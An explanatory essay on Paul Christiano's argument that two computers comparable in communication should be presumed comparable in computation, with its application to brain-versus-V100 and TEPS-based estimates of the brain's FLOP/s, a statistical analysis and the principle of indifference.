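# Comparing two computers by one shared measurement: the argument for expecting similarity on the rest

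## What is the argument, and who made it?

The similarity argument is that if two computers are about equal in the only respect you can compare, such as how fast they move data between their parts, your middle guess should be that they are about equal in other respects too. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made the argument while advising on a comparison between the human brain and the machines that might match it. The source is *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, a set of notes from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

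### What there is to compare

Christiano sorts a computer's resources into three broad categories, which he finds in many of the abstract models used in computer science, though their exact meaning varies by model. Memory is how much data the machine can store, communication is how much information it can send between its parts in a given time, and computation is how many operations it can perform. Each is a dimension, meaning one measurable aspect of the machine's power. A shortage in one can waste the others. For example, a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly.

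The usual measure of computation is the FLOP/s, short for floating-point operations per second. A computer stores a floating-point number in something like scientific notation, as a string of digits multiplied by a power of some base. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers.

There are several measures of communication. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from and write to its memory. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures communication through a task. The computer receives a large random graph (a set of points joined by links, or edges) and searches outward through it from a starting point, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. The search involves very little arithmetic, so its speed depends mostly on how long the computer takes to fetch the next piece of the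 graph.

Suppose, with invented figures, that your laptop has a memory bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, 16 gigabytes of memory and a top speed of 10^12 (a trillion) FLOP/s. All you know about your colleague's laptop is that a test measured its memory bandwidth at 40 gigabytes per second. Your laptop is the reference machine, the well-measured computer you judge the less-known one against.

The log ratio is a convenient way to express the comparison. It is the base-ten logarithm of the ratio of one machine's value to the other's. A log ratio of 0 means the two values are equal, 1 means the first is ten times the second (one order of magnitude), and −1 means the first is a tenth of the second. For the two laptops' bandwidth, the log ratio is log10(40/50), or about −0.1. The logarithm suits hardware because computers differ by multiples. A machine with half your laptop's speed and one with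 double its speed are equally far from it in log ratio (−0.3 and 0.3), but in FLOP/s the faster one is twice as far away.

Christiano refers to "comparable" computers but doesn't define the term numerically. A workable reading is that the two are within a factor of ten of each other, so the base-10 logarithm of their ratio is between −1 and 1.

A median guess is the value you think is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the similarity argument is right, your median guesses for your colleague's laptop should be a top speed of roughly 10^12 FLOP/s and roughly 16 gigabytes of memory.

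### Why the question came up

Comparing a computer with the brain requires an argument because the brain, unlike a laptop, has no published specifications. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do the various tasks that people do. Older forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had relied on when computer hardware would match the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, took up the hardware part of the problem. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software.

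Carlsmith only tries to estimate how much computational power would be enough. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and looks at the old bridge first. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough. A builder might manage with far fewer, but we can't tell how many fewer from the old bridge.

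He considered four methods:

1. The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's cells and signals in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.
2. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales the FLOP/s of those systems up to the whole brain.
3. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts, and the physical minimum cost of erasing a bit of information to put a ceiling on the FLOP/s required.
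4. The communication method treats the amount of information that the brain moves around as evidence of how much it computes.

Christiano's argument belongs to the communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly. The method needs an estimate of how much the brain communicates and a premise linking communication to computation, of the form "if the brain communicates this much, then so many FLOP/s are probably enough". The similarity argument is one way to support that second premise.

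Carlsmith wanted to estimate the brain's computation, but Christiano's reason for starting with communication was that it may be easier to estimate. The difficulty of counting the brain's operations supports him, because you must first decide what an operation is. The brain opens and closes ion channels (tiny gates in the membranes of its cells) far more often than it passes signals from one neuron to the next, and Carlsmith points out that anyone who counts only the signals needs to justify leaving out the gates. Communication is more clearly defined. Over long distances it travels mainly along axons, the fibres that carry neurons' electrical pulses. Christiano expects the brain's other means of communication to carry less, because the brain devotes a sizeable part of its energy and volume to axons, which would be odd if it had something better. An estimate can therefore start from the number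 of axons, the rate of the pulses and the information in each pulse.

An estimate of this kind is also useful by itself, because a machine can't simulate the brain if it can't handle the communication the simulation needs. But Christiano notes that the distinction between communication and computation blurs over very short distances, and that even a multiplication is in some sense mostly communication.

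### The argument in steps

Open Philanthropy compiled the notes partly from conversation and partly from electronic messages, and Carlsmith describes his interview notes in general as non-verbatim, published with the experts' approval. The wording is therefore a summary that Christiano accepted and may not be his own phrasing. Laid out in order, the reasoning runs:

1. Two computers are comparable on one dimension, for example communication.
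2. You cannot measure how they compare on any other dimension.
3. In that position "it would be strange to have a strong view about which is better".
4. So, on each of the other dimensions, your median guess should be that the two are comparable.

The notes call this an a priori argument, meaning that you can make it before you have any evidence about the other dimensions. It depends most on the third step. A strong view that your colleague's laptop computes faster than yours would mean giving that outcome a probability of, say, 90 per cent. A single bandwidth test that came out nearly level doesn't justify that view or the opposite one. If you think the log ratio is about equally likely to be above or below 0, then your median is about 0. You could still lean slightly one way, which is perhaps why Christiano concludes that the machines are "comparable" rather than "equal".

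The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a median doesn't show how far off you might be. You could think there is a 40 per cent chance that your colleague's laptop is more than ten times slower than yours, a 40 per cent chance that it is more than ten times faster, and a 20 per cent chance that it falls in between. Your median guess would still be that the two are comparable, although you would expect that guess to be wrong. Whether the spread should be so wide depends on how closely the dimensions of real computers are correlated, which the four steps don't address.

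The conclusion also applies to each dimension separately. If you give each of five unmeasured dimensions a 70 per cent chance of being comparable, and treat them as independent, the chance that all five are comparable is only about 17 per cent. Expecting a computer to match the reference machine in every respect therefore goes well beyond the argument.

The argument also doesn't imply that the two computers would do equally well at any particular job. Performance depends on software, and Carlsmith repeatedly says that the right software for a brain-sized computer may be very hard to create. Christiano also describes how two computers that differ in computation and communication could perform equally well overall. If extra computation brings less and less benefit while communication stays fixed, a machine with less computation than the brain might still match the brain's overall performance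 by having more communication.

The argument depends on the second step. Once you learn that your colleague bought the laptop for video games and that it has a powerful graphics card, you have good reason to think it is the faster machine, and the bandwidth test alone no longer determines your guess. Carlsmith likewise points out that people know a good deal about brains and computers besides how their communication compares, including something about their memory and energy use, and that a full comparison would have to include all of this.

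### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith made small but important changes to the argument when he restated it in his own report. The dimension on which the two computers match must now be "important to performance", and the conclusion holds "other things equal". He also gives a different reason for the conclusion, suggesting that the known dimension reflects the engineer's overall skill, which the engineer presumably also brought to the parts you cannot inspect. He uses cheesecakes as an analogy. If all you know is that Bob's crusts are about as good as Maria's, your best median guess is that they are comparable cooks and that their fillings are about equally good too.

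These two reasons support the same conclusion separately. Christiano's is ignorance. You have nothing to tell the machines apart, so you should not favour either. But that kind of ignorance does not require a match in communication. Carlsmith recognises this in a note on the case where all you know is that both computers are green. Even there, he says, it would seem strange to think that the one on the left is probably better. If that is right, a shared colour gives you the same median as a shared bandwidth, and measuring bandwidth has added nothing. The engineer's skill would explain why bandwidth should count for more than colour, because skill could raise several dimensions together. But this is a factual assumption that could be false, and it is much less obvious for an evolved brain than for a laptop.

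### How much weight it bears

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano "puts some weight on" this type of argument, and they record no stronger endorsement. The argument appears as an example in a longer discussion of how designers divide energy and space between communication and computation, a little before Christiano's estimate that the brain communicates no faster than a single graphics processor. Carlsmith was less supportive. He had not vetted the estimates, did not put much weight on them, and included the communication method mostly in the hope that someone would take it further. He offered the simple version to "those drawn to simple a priori arguments", without clearly including himself among them.

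The communication method can also estimate the brain's computation by using a fixed ratio, an approach that is easy to confuse with Christiano's argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared TEPS with FLOP/s in eight leading supercomputers, found a fairly steady ratio between them, and multiplied its estimate of the brain's TEPS by that ratio. This works however large or small the brain's communication is, provided that the ratio holds for brains. Christiano's argument starts from a match in communication between the brain and some machine, and needs no survey of machines. The two approaches are similar in practice, because guessing that the brain also matches that machine in computation is in effect guessing that it has the same ratio of computation to communication.

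Christiano himself raised the difficulty that the result depends on the choice of reference machine. Traditional CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, did less computation for each unit of communication than the graphics processors (GPUs) that now run AI software. He thinks this is partly because programs are easier to write when they can use anything in memory without regard to the communication required. Applying a traditional CPU's ratio to the brain would give a very low estimate of the brain's computation, while applying a GPU's ratio to the same brain measurement would give a higher one.

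## What does it say about the brain and a graphics processor?

Christiano applied the similarity argument to the V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia built for data centres. Carlsmith puts its price in 2020 at about $10,000 and its speed at about 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia publishes the V100's communication speeds, but Christiano had to estimate the brain's. He began with the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send along their axons.

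### How much information the brain moves

A neuron's spikes look much alike, so most of the information lies in when they arrive. If a neuron fires about once a second and the cells receiving its spikes can tell arrival times apart to the nearest millisecond, each spike could fall in any of 1,000 slots. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely slots takes log2(1,000) bits, or about 10, so its axon carries about 10 bits per second.

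The result depends little on timing precision. If the brain could use differences of a microsecond instead of a millisecond, each spike would carry log2(1,000,000) bits, or about 20, which is only twice as many. The firing rate has a larger effect, because a neuron that fires twice as often sends nearly twice the information. The calculation also treats a spike as equally likely in every time slot. If you could partly predict when a neuron will fire, from its own past or from its neighbours, each spike would carry less information.

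Christiano next counts axons, starting with the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. He estimates that it contains roughly 10^8 (100 million) axons and says that they account for a significant fraction of the length of all axons. At 10 bits per second each, they carry 10^9 bits per second, or about 1.25 × 10^8 bytes per second. His figure for all long-distance communication in the brain is 10^9 bytes per second, eight times as much, which leaves room for the other long axons. In the endnotes to his Open Philanthropy report, Carlsmith quotes a count of more than 200 million callosal axons. Using 200 million would double the callosal traffic, but it would still be only a quarter of Christiano's total.

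Christiano estimates that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second over short distances, where a neuron can reach about 10 million of its neighbours. He based this on estimates of the total length of axons and dendrites, the branches through which neurons send and receive signals. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons sends 10 bits per second, the total is 10^12 bits per second, or about 1.25 × 10^11 bytes. He expects the traffic over very short distances to be even greater, but doesn't estimate it.

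### Matching the levels

The V100 also communicates at different speeds, exchanging about 10^12 bytes per second with its own memory, which Christiano counts as on-chip communication, and about 3 × 10^11 with the outside. It isn't obvious which of these figures to compare with which of the brain's, since a few millimetres of brain have little in common with a few millimetres of silicon.

Christiano's solution was to ask how much stored information each kind of connection can reach. He describes this only briefly, but we can check it with Carlsmith's figures. The V100's memory holds about 3 × 10^10 bytes. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, or about 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. A neighbourhood of 10 million neurons therefore contains 10^10 to 10^11 synapses. If each stores about a byte, as Carlsmith assumes, the neighbourhood holds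 10^10 to 10^11 bytes, a range that includes the V100's memory. So the brain's short-distance communication should be compared with the V100's memory bandwidth. Long-distance connections reach the synapses of the whole brain, which correspond to the memory of a cluster of V100s, so communication over these connections should be compared with the V100's off-chip speed.

With this matching, the V100 exceeds the brain at both levels, by a factor of about 10 over short distances (10^12 against 10^11) and about 300 over long distances (3 × 10^11 against 10^9). The base-10 log ratio of the brain to the V100 is −1 over short distances and about −2.5 over long distances.

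One V100 has as much memory as one neighbourhood of 10 million neurons, but the brain has enough neurons for 10,000 such neighbourhoods, so it has far more memory in total. The figure of 10^11 bytes per second is the traffic of all the neighbourhoods together, and a single one would move only about 10^7 bytes per second. For a similar amount of stored information, the V100 therefore communicates about 100,000 times faster than the brain does, which is an even larger advantage than it has over the whole brain.

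### From communication to computation

Christiano says in Open Philanthropy's notes that, if we knew nothing else about the brain, these figures might suggest that its computational capacity is "less than, or at least comparable to" the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. This goes slightly beyond his stated argument, which starts from two computers with comparable communication. The short-distance figures differ by just under a factor of ten, and the long-distance figures differ by much more.

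The extension is still reasonable. If communication doesn't help predict computation, and you have no other reason to favour either machine, your median guess for the brain stays at 10^14. If machines that are worse at communication also tend to be worse at computation, your median should be lower. You would need a reason to think that the brain's weaker communication allows more computation, or some other evidence in its favour, to put the median higher. Without such evidence, your median should be at most 10^14, though the brain's actual computation could be far higher.

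Christiano thought the comparison would still have some value even if other methods gave higher estimates of the brain's computation. In his view, estimates of communication are plausibly more robust, and they offer a different indication of how the brain compares with our computers.

A fixed-ratio estimate from the same data is lower. The V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s with a memory bandwidth of 10^12 bytes per second, which is 100 operations per byte. Multiplying the brain's 10^11 bytes per second by 100 gives 10^13 FLOP/s. The V100 performs about 330 operations for every byte moved off the chip, and multiplying the brain's 10^9 bytes per second by that ratio gives only about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Christiano didn't make this calculation, though his phrase "less than, or at least comparable to" is loose enough to include its results.

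The two rules are easy to compare in symbols. Write C for computation and B for communication:

- The similarity argument sets C(brain) ≈ C(machine), provided that B(brain) and B(machine) are comparable.
- The fixed-ratio estimate sets C(brain) ≈ C(machine) × B(brain) / B(machine).

They agree when the brain and the graphics processor communicate equally fast. Otherwise they differ by the ratio of the two speeds, which is 10 for short distances and 300 for long ones.

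### Choosing a different machine

The argument doesn't require the V100. The invented laptop from the previous section has a memory bandwidth of 5 × 10^10 bytes per second and a speed of 10^12 FLOP/s. Its bandwidth is half of the brain's short-distance figure, so it is a closer match to the brain than the V100 is. With the laptop, the similarity argument gives a median of 10^12 FLOP/s for the brain, a hundred times lower than with the V100, even though the brain's estimated communication hasn't changed.

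The fixed-ratio estimate varies less in this example because it depends only on how the reference machine divides its resources, while the similarity estimate also depends on the machine's size. The laptop performs 20 operations per byte, so the brain would perform 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a fifth of what the V100's ratio gives. Ten V100s working together have the same ratio of computation to memory bandwidth as one, so they give the same fixed-ratio estimate. But using all ten as the reference machine, and accepting the looser match in communication, would make the similarity estimate ten times higher.

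Scaling the V100 up or down can't match the brain's communication over both short and long distances. A processor with a tenth of the V100's bandwidth and a tenth of its speed would match the brain over short distances, and both rules would then give 10^13 FLOP/s. It would still be about 30 times ahead of the brain over long distances. Anyone choosing the machine that best matches the brain therefore has to decide which kind of communication counts.

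### The estimate from graph searches

AI Impacts had already made that decision differently. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, the group treated the brain as a large graph in which the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links. A brain cannot take the TEPS test, but each time a spike crosses a synapse you can count one traversed edge. The brain's score is then the number of synapses multiplied by the average number of spikes that cross each one per second:

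(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The top of this range is about 36 times the bottom, mostly because the firing rate is uncertain. The fastest computer on the TEPS test in late 2014 was Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's range.

The estimate relies on several assumptions, most of which AI Impacts states openly:

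1. The communication that matters runs between neurons. The estimate leaves out signals within a neuron, so it may be too low.
2. A spike crossing a synapse is equivalent to a computer following one link. A spike could carry more information than that if the brain uses fine differences in timing, but one of the page's authors expects this to change the answer by less than about a factor of two.
3. Spikes cross the average synapse as often as the average neuron fires. This would be false if the busiest neurons had unusually many synapses, or unusually few.
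4. It makes little difference which links the brain uses most. If most spikes travel along short connections, a computer might find the work easier than the test suggests.
5. The brain's graph is similar enough to the graphs in the test. Those have up to 2 × 10^12 points with an average of 32 links each, while the brain has about 10^11 neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each.

AI Impacts argues that the mismatch in the last item shouldn't matter much. Ten connected points with ten links each behave much like one point with about ninety links, so the amount of work depends mostly on the total number of links and how often the computer follows them. The random graphs in the test should also be particularly hard to search. If more of the brain's connections are local, its graph should be somewhat easier.

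Converting TEPS to FLOP/s requires a further assumption, which is the least secure. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses a ratio from eight supercomputers. For each TFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP/s) of computation, these machines achieved a mean of 1.7 GTEPS and a median of 1.9, where a GTEPS is 10^9 TEPS. This is between 500 and 600 floating-point operations for each link. Dividing the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS by the median gives about 9,000 to 337,000 TFLOP/s, or 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Using the mean instead raises both ends by about 12 per cent, which is trivial compared with the width of the range. Carlsmith rounds the result to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

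All this assumes that the brain has the same ratio as the supercomputers. AI Impacts says it has not investigated how likely that is. The TEPS estimate doesn't depend on the ratio.

### Why the two routes disagree

The V100 comparison gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, while the graph-search method gives at least about 10^16. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least about 100, and by more than 3,000 at the top of AI Impacts' range.

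Most of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as communication. When a neuron fires, Christiano counts the spike once, as a message travelling along an axon. AI Impacts counts it at every synapse it reaches, which by its own figures means about 1,800 to 3,200 times. If each arrival at a synapse carries Christiano's 10 bits, the brain moves about 2 × 10^13 to 8 × 10^14 bytes per second, which is 20 to 800 times the V100's memory bandwidth instead of a tenth of it. At the V100's 100 operations per byte, the fixed-ratio estimate becomes 2 × 10^15 to 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. With only the way of counting spikes changed, both ends of the estimate are within about a factor of four of AI Impacts' result.

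Which count is right depends on the comparison. Much of the communication needed to deliver a spike to thousands of separate synapses happens over very short distances, and Christiano left such communication out of his comparison. The V100 also moves data over very short distances, between its arithmetic units and the small stores of data beside them, at rates much higher than its memory bandwidth. Counting every synapse in the brain but only memory bandwidth in the V100 would therefore understate the V100's communication relative to the brain's. But a V100 running a straightforward simulation of the brain would have to fetch the strength of each synapse from memory whenever a spike arrived there, so the larger count is the relevant one for that job.

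The reference machines also differ greatly in size. Sequoia's top speed was roughly 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 200 times the V100's. The brain's TEPS range includes Sequoia's score, so applying the similarity argument directly, without AI Impacts' ratio, would give a median of about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain.

| Reference machine | Measure of communication | Machine | Brain | Similarity argument (FLOP/s) | Fixed-ratio estimate (FLOP/s) |
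|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (invented figures) | Memory bandwidth, bytes/s | 5 × 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 |
| V100 | Short-distance, bytes/s | 10^12 | 10^11 | 10^14 or less | 10^13 |
| V100 | Long-distance, bytes/s | 3 × 10^11 | 10^9 | 10^14 or less | 3 × 10^11 |
| Sequoia, with the median ratio of eight supercomputers | TEPS | 2.3 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 |

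The laptop, the V100 and Sequoia are each arguably comparable to the brain on some measure of communication, and applying the similarity argument to them gives medians that span a factor of 20,000. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs a reason to prefer one machine and one measure, which the argument doesn't provide. How much the ratio varies between computers is a separate question.

The number format complicates the comparison further, because a FLOP/s figure doesn't show how many digits the numbers had. The TOP500, the main ranking of supercomputers, reports speeds in double precision, a 64-bit format that gives the best answers for many of the problems these machines solve (AIwire, 2024). AI software can work with less accuracy, so makers of AI chips quote speeds in shorter formats, in which the chips run much faster. In a recent example from R&D World, a trade publication, Google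 claims 42.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a pod of its Ironwood AI chips. That figure is for an 8-bit format, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s that the El Capitan supercomputer achieved in 64-bit arithmetic.

The two brain estimates are probably further apart than they appear, because they seem to use different number formats. The V100's 10^14 FLOP/s is a speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Its peak in double precision is about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so in that format the similarity argument would put the brain at or below 7 × 10^12. AI Impacts' supercomputer speeds are probably in double precision already, as is usual for such machines. If both estimates used double precision, they would be more than 1,000 times apart at their nearest, instead of 100.

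### Carlsmith's assessment

Christiano's figures for the brain, even if right, cover only communication. Carlsmith added memory and power to the comparison. In his cheesecake analogy, if you also know that Maria's jelly toppings are much worse than Bob's, you should consider that before guessing about the fillings.

The brain has far more memory than a V100. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses storing about a byte each, it has as much memory as roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Carlsmith notes that this suggests a corresponding increase in the FLOP/s we attribute to the brain. Multiplying a V100's FLOP/s by those numbers gives 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, thousands of times more than the estimate based on communication. If Christiano had known the brain's memory and not its communication, the similarity argument would have led him to compare the brain with a cluster of thousands of V100s.

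Power is harder to interpret. The V100 uses 300 watts and the brain uses 20. You could take the brain's low consumption as a sign of good design, and therefore expect more computation from it. Or you could treat power as a limit on computation, since 20 watts at the V100's efficiency would support only about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says only that the overall comparison becomes more complicated, which seems fair, because the three dimensions lead to different conclusions and he has no rule for weighing them.

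He lists three more general problems with reasoning from communication to computation. The best balance between the two varies with the task, the balance in human-made computers has changed over time, and evolution faces different constraints than chip designers do. For the graph-search route, he adds that the brain may have more relevant links than synapses, or more relevant points than neurons, which could happen if important communication takes place within dendrites. This would raise the estimate.

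The main general question behind all of these, he says, is whether the relation between communication and computation in human-built machines provides much evidence about the same relation in the brain. He doesn't answer it, though he thinks approaches of this kind may well prove helpful after more work.

His other methods give some idea of where the two results fall. The figures below are amounts of computation that might be enough to match the brain's performance, and some come from models he thinks are probably wasteful.

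| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, low | About 1 operation per spike through a synapse, with simple models of neurons | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Mechanistic, high | About 100 operations per spike through a synapse, with more detailed neurons | 10^15 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's estimate for the retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
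| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy budget and the physical cost of erasing bits | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with the V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | TEPS converted to FLOP/s | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith takes the mechanistic estimates most seriously, and they run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The V100 result is compatible with the lower part of that range and the TEPS result with the top, so both are consistent with his other evidence but do little to narrow the range. He judges overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, which is ten times the V100 figure and a tenth of the lowest TEPS figure. Falling between the two results adds little support to that judgement, because estimates so far apart would have bracketed almost any answer near the middle of his range. Counting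 operations alone, the V100 estimate implies that a single V100 would have been enough in 2020, while the TEPS estimate implies that between 100 and 3,000 would have been needed.

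## Why should similarity be the median guess?

The similarity argument gave a median estimate for the brain of 10^12 FLOP/s when the reference machine was a laptop, and 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s when it was Sequoia. At least one of these must be wrong. To find out when the argument can be trusted, we can first prove it for the easiest case, two machines we can't tell apart, and then see what changes as we learn more about them.

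### The proof

Suppose two computers are in sealed crates, and you toss a coin to decide which to call A and which to call B. Let r1 be the log ratio of A to B on the dimension you can measure, say communication, and r2 the log ratio on one you can't, say computation. Let p(r1, r2) be the probability density you give to each pair of values.

1. Exchange the names. Every ratio turns upside down, so r1 becomes −r1 and r2 becomes −r2.
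2. You know nothing about A that you don't also know about B, so the exchange should leave your beliefs unchanged: p(r1, r2) = p(−r1, −r2).
3. You now measure communication and find that the machines are equal. Put r1 = 0 into the equation, and it becomes p(0, r2) = p(0, −r2).
4. A is therefore as likely to compute ten times faster than B as ten times slower, and the same goes for every other factor. Half the probability lies on each side of 0, so the median of r2 is 0.

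The proof doesn't depend on the shape of p. Communication and computation could be positively correlated, unrelated, or negatively correlated, as they would be if designers cut bandwidth to make arithmetic faster. The proof also works if you learn only that the machines are comparable on communication, with r1 between −1 and 1, because that remains true when A and B are swapped. It fails if you learn that A communicates ten times faster, because after the swap B would be the faster one.

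But you could have left out the third step. Your beliefs were already symmetric before you measured anything, and your median for r2 was already 0, so finding a match in communication didn't change it. This is why the median is the same for Carlsmith's two green computers as for two computers with equal bandwidth. A match could be evidence about computation only by changing how far from 0 you expect r2 to be.

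### What a correlation adds

Putting numbers on this requires a model of how the two dimensions vary together. The simplest is the bivariate normal distribution, in which each log ratio follows a bell curve and one number, the correlation ρ, describes the link between them. ρ runs from −1 to 1, and in this model 0 means no link. The curves are centered on m1 and m2, the log ratios you expect before measuring, and have spreads (standard deviations) s1 and s2. A spread of 2 means you think there is about a two-thirds chance that the true ratio is within a factor of 100 of what you expect.

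Once you have measured r1, the model gives

- median of r2 = m2 + b(r1 − m1), where b = ρ·s2/s1
- spread of r2 = s2·√(1 − ρ²)

The slope b is the fraction of any surprise on the measured dimension that you should carry over to the other dimension. The table shows four cases, with invented values and a spread of 2 on both dimensions.

| Expected before measuring | Correlation | Measured | Median on the other dimension | 80 per cent range |
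|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equal on both | 0 | Equal | Equal | A from 366 times behind to 366 times ahead |
| A and B equal on both | 0.7 | Equal | Equal | A from 68 times behind to 68 times ahead |
| A and B equal on both | 0.7 | A ten times ahead | A five times ahead | A from 14 times behind to 340 times ahead |
| A 100 times behind on both | 0.7 | Equal | A four times behind | A from 270 times behind to 17 times ahead |

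In the first two rows, the median stays at parity, as the proof requires, and the correlation only narrows the range. Even with a correlation of 0.7, which many people would call strong, the range runs from 68 times slower to 68 times faster.

In the third row, A's tenfold lead shrinks to a fivefold one. Some of what puts a machine ahead in communication has no effect on its computation, so only part of the lead should carry over. The V100's tenfold lead over the brain in short-distance communication would shrink in the same way, which puts the brain's median at a fifth of the V100's speed, or 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. This falls between the estimates from the two rules compared in the last section. If you expected parity beforehand, b = 0 leaves the brain's median at the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s, while b = 1 carries the whole lead over and gives the fixed-ratio estimate of 10^13. Choosing between the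 rules means choosing b, which depends on how closely the dimensions move together in real machines.

The last row shows a case where similarity is the wrong median guess. Suppose A is a cheap phone and B is a server. You expect the phone to be a hundred times slower at both computation and communication, but a test finds that they communicate equally fast. This surprising result should raise your estimate of the phone's computing speed from a hundredth of the server's to about a quarter, but not to parity. The chance that the phone computes faster than the server rises from 16 per cent to about 34 per cent.

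More generally, when the measured dimension comes out equal, the formula reduces to m2 − b·m1. This is 0 if you expected no difference on either dimension, which is Christiano's case of ignorance. It is also 0 if you expected the same gap on both and b is 1, so that a match on one cancels the whole expected gap on the other. Carlsmith's remark about the engineer's skill supports this second case by giving a reason for the dimensions to move together. The first defence concerns m1 and m2 and the second concerns b, so either can succeed where the other fails.

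So far r1 has been exact. If the measurement contains random error with a spread of e, the slope falls to

b = ρ·s1·s2/(s1² + e²)

because some of any apparent lead is now likely to be error. With s1 = s2 = 2, ρ = 0.7 and e = 1, b drops from 0.7 to 0.56. A measured tenfold lead then suggests a lead of about 3.6 on the other dimension, and the phone that seemed to match the server falls back to nearly eight times slower. For the two machines in crates the median stays at parity, but the 80 per cent range widens from a factor of 68 either way to a factor of about 100.

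An error spread of 1 may be too small for the brain, since the two ways of counting its spikes differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If the error spread e is 2 instead, b is 0.35, and a measured tenfold lead implies a lead of little more than twofold.

### Median and mean

The proof works with logarithms, but its result for the median carries over to the plain ratio of the machines' speeds. Taking a logarithm keeps numbers in the same order, so the value with half the probability above it and half below stays in the middle. If the median log ratio is 0, the median ratio is therefore 1. The median difference between the machines' speeds must also be 0, because exchanging the machines' names reverses the sign of the difference.

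The mean ratio of two computers' speeds depends on which speed you divide by the other. Suppose A is equally likely to be 100 times faster than B or 100 times slower. The average of 100 and 1/100 is about 50, so on average A is about 50 times faster. But if you divide B's speed by A's instead, B is on average about 50 times faster. Both calculations are correct. Large ratios raise the average far more than small ones can lower it, because a ratio can't fall below zero.

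In the normal model, the logarithm of the mean ratio exceeds the median log ratio by about 1.15 times the square of the spread. For equal communication and a correlation of 0.7, the spread is 1.43, so the mean ratio of A's speed to B's is a little over 220, and so is the mean ratio of B's speed to A's. If B is your laptop and you must buy enough copies of it to match A, there is an even chance that one will be enough, but the average number needed is more than 200, and the average is what should matter to someone paying for the machines.

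With the same spread, A has only about a 52 per cent chance of being within a factor of ten of B on the unmeasured dimension. The chance would be 38 per cent with no correlation, so the match in communication raises it only a little. If there are three unmeasured dimensions, each with this correlation and otherwise independent of one another, the chance that A is comparable on all of them is about 14 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of comparability on even one dimension, you would need a correlation of about 0.95, given the spread of 2.

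### The principle of indifference

Every step in the proof is algebra except the second, where you treat A and B alike because you can't tell them apart. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace based the whole theory of chance on a similar rule in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture. He defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases. The cases must be equally possible, by which he meant that we are "equally undecided about" them. In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) named the rule the principle of indifference. Under this principle, if you know of no reason to favour one alternative over another, they are equally probable relative to what you know.

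Keynes stated the rule and then showed that it leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the size or population of countries, the rule implies that a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. It also implies that he is as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the first two conclusions together imply that he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France.

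Another of his examples, which he took from the philosopher Johannes von Kries, shows that the median can depend on how you describe a quantity. You know that a substance's specific volume (its volume relative to that of an equal mass of water) is between 1 and 3. If you spread your belief evenly over that range, the median is 2. The substance's density is 1 divided by its specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. If you spread your belief evenly over that range instead, the median density is 2/3, which means a specific volume of 1.5.

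A change of scale preserves the median only if you keep the same beliefs. Here the beliefs differ, because an even spread over volumes is an uneven spread over densities. The proof for the two crates avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on an even spread. Exchanging the names turns a ratio into its reciprocal, and 1 is the only positive number that equals its own reciprocal, so you can find the median without first choosing a scale.

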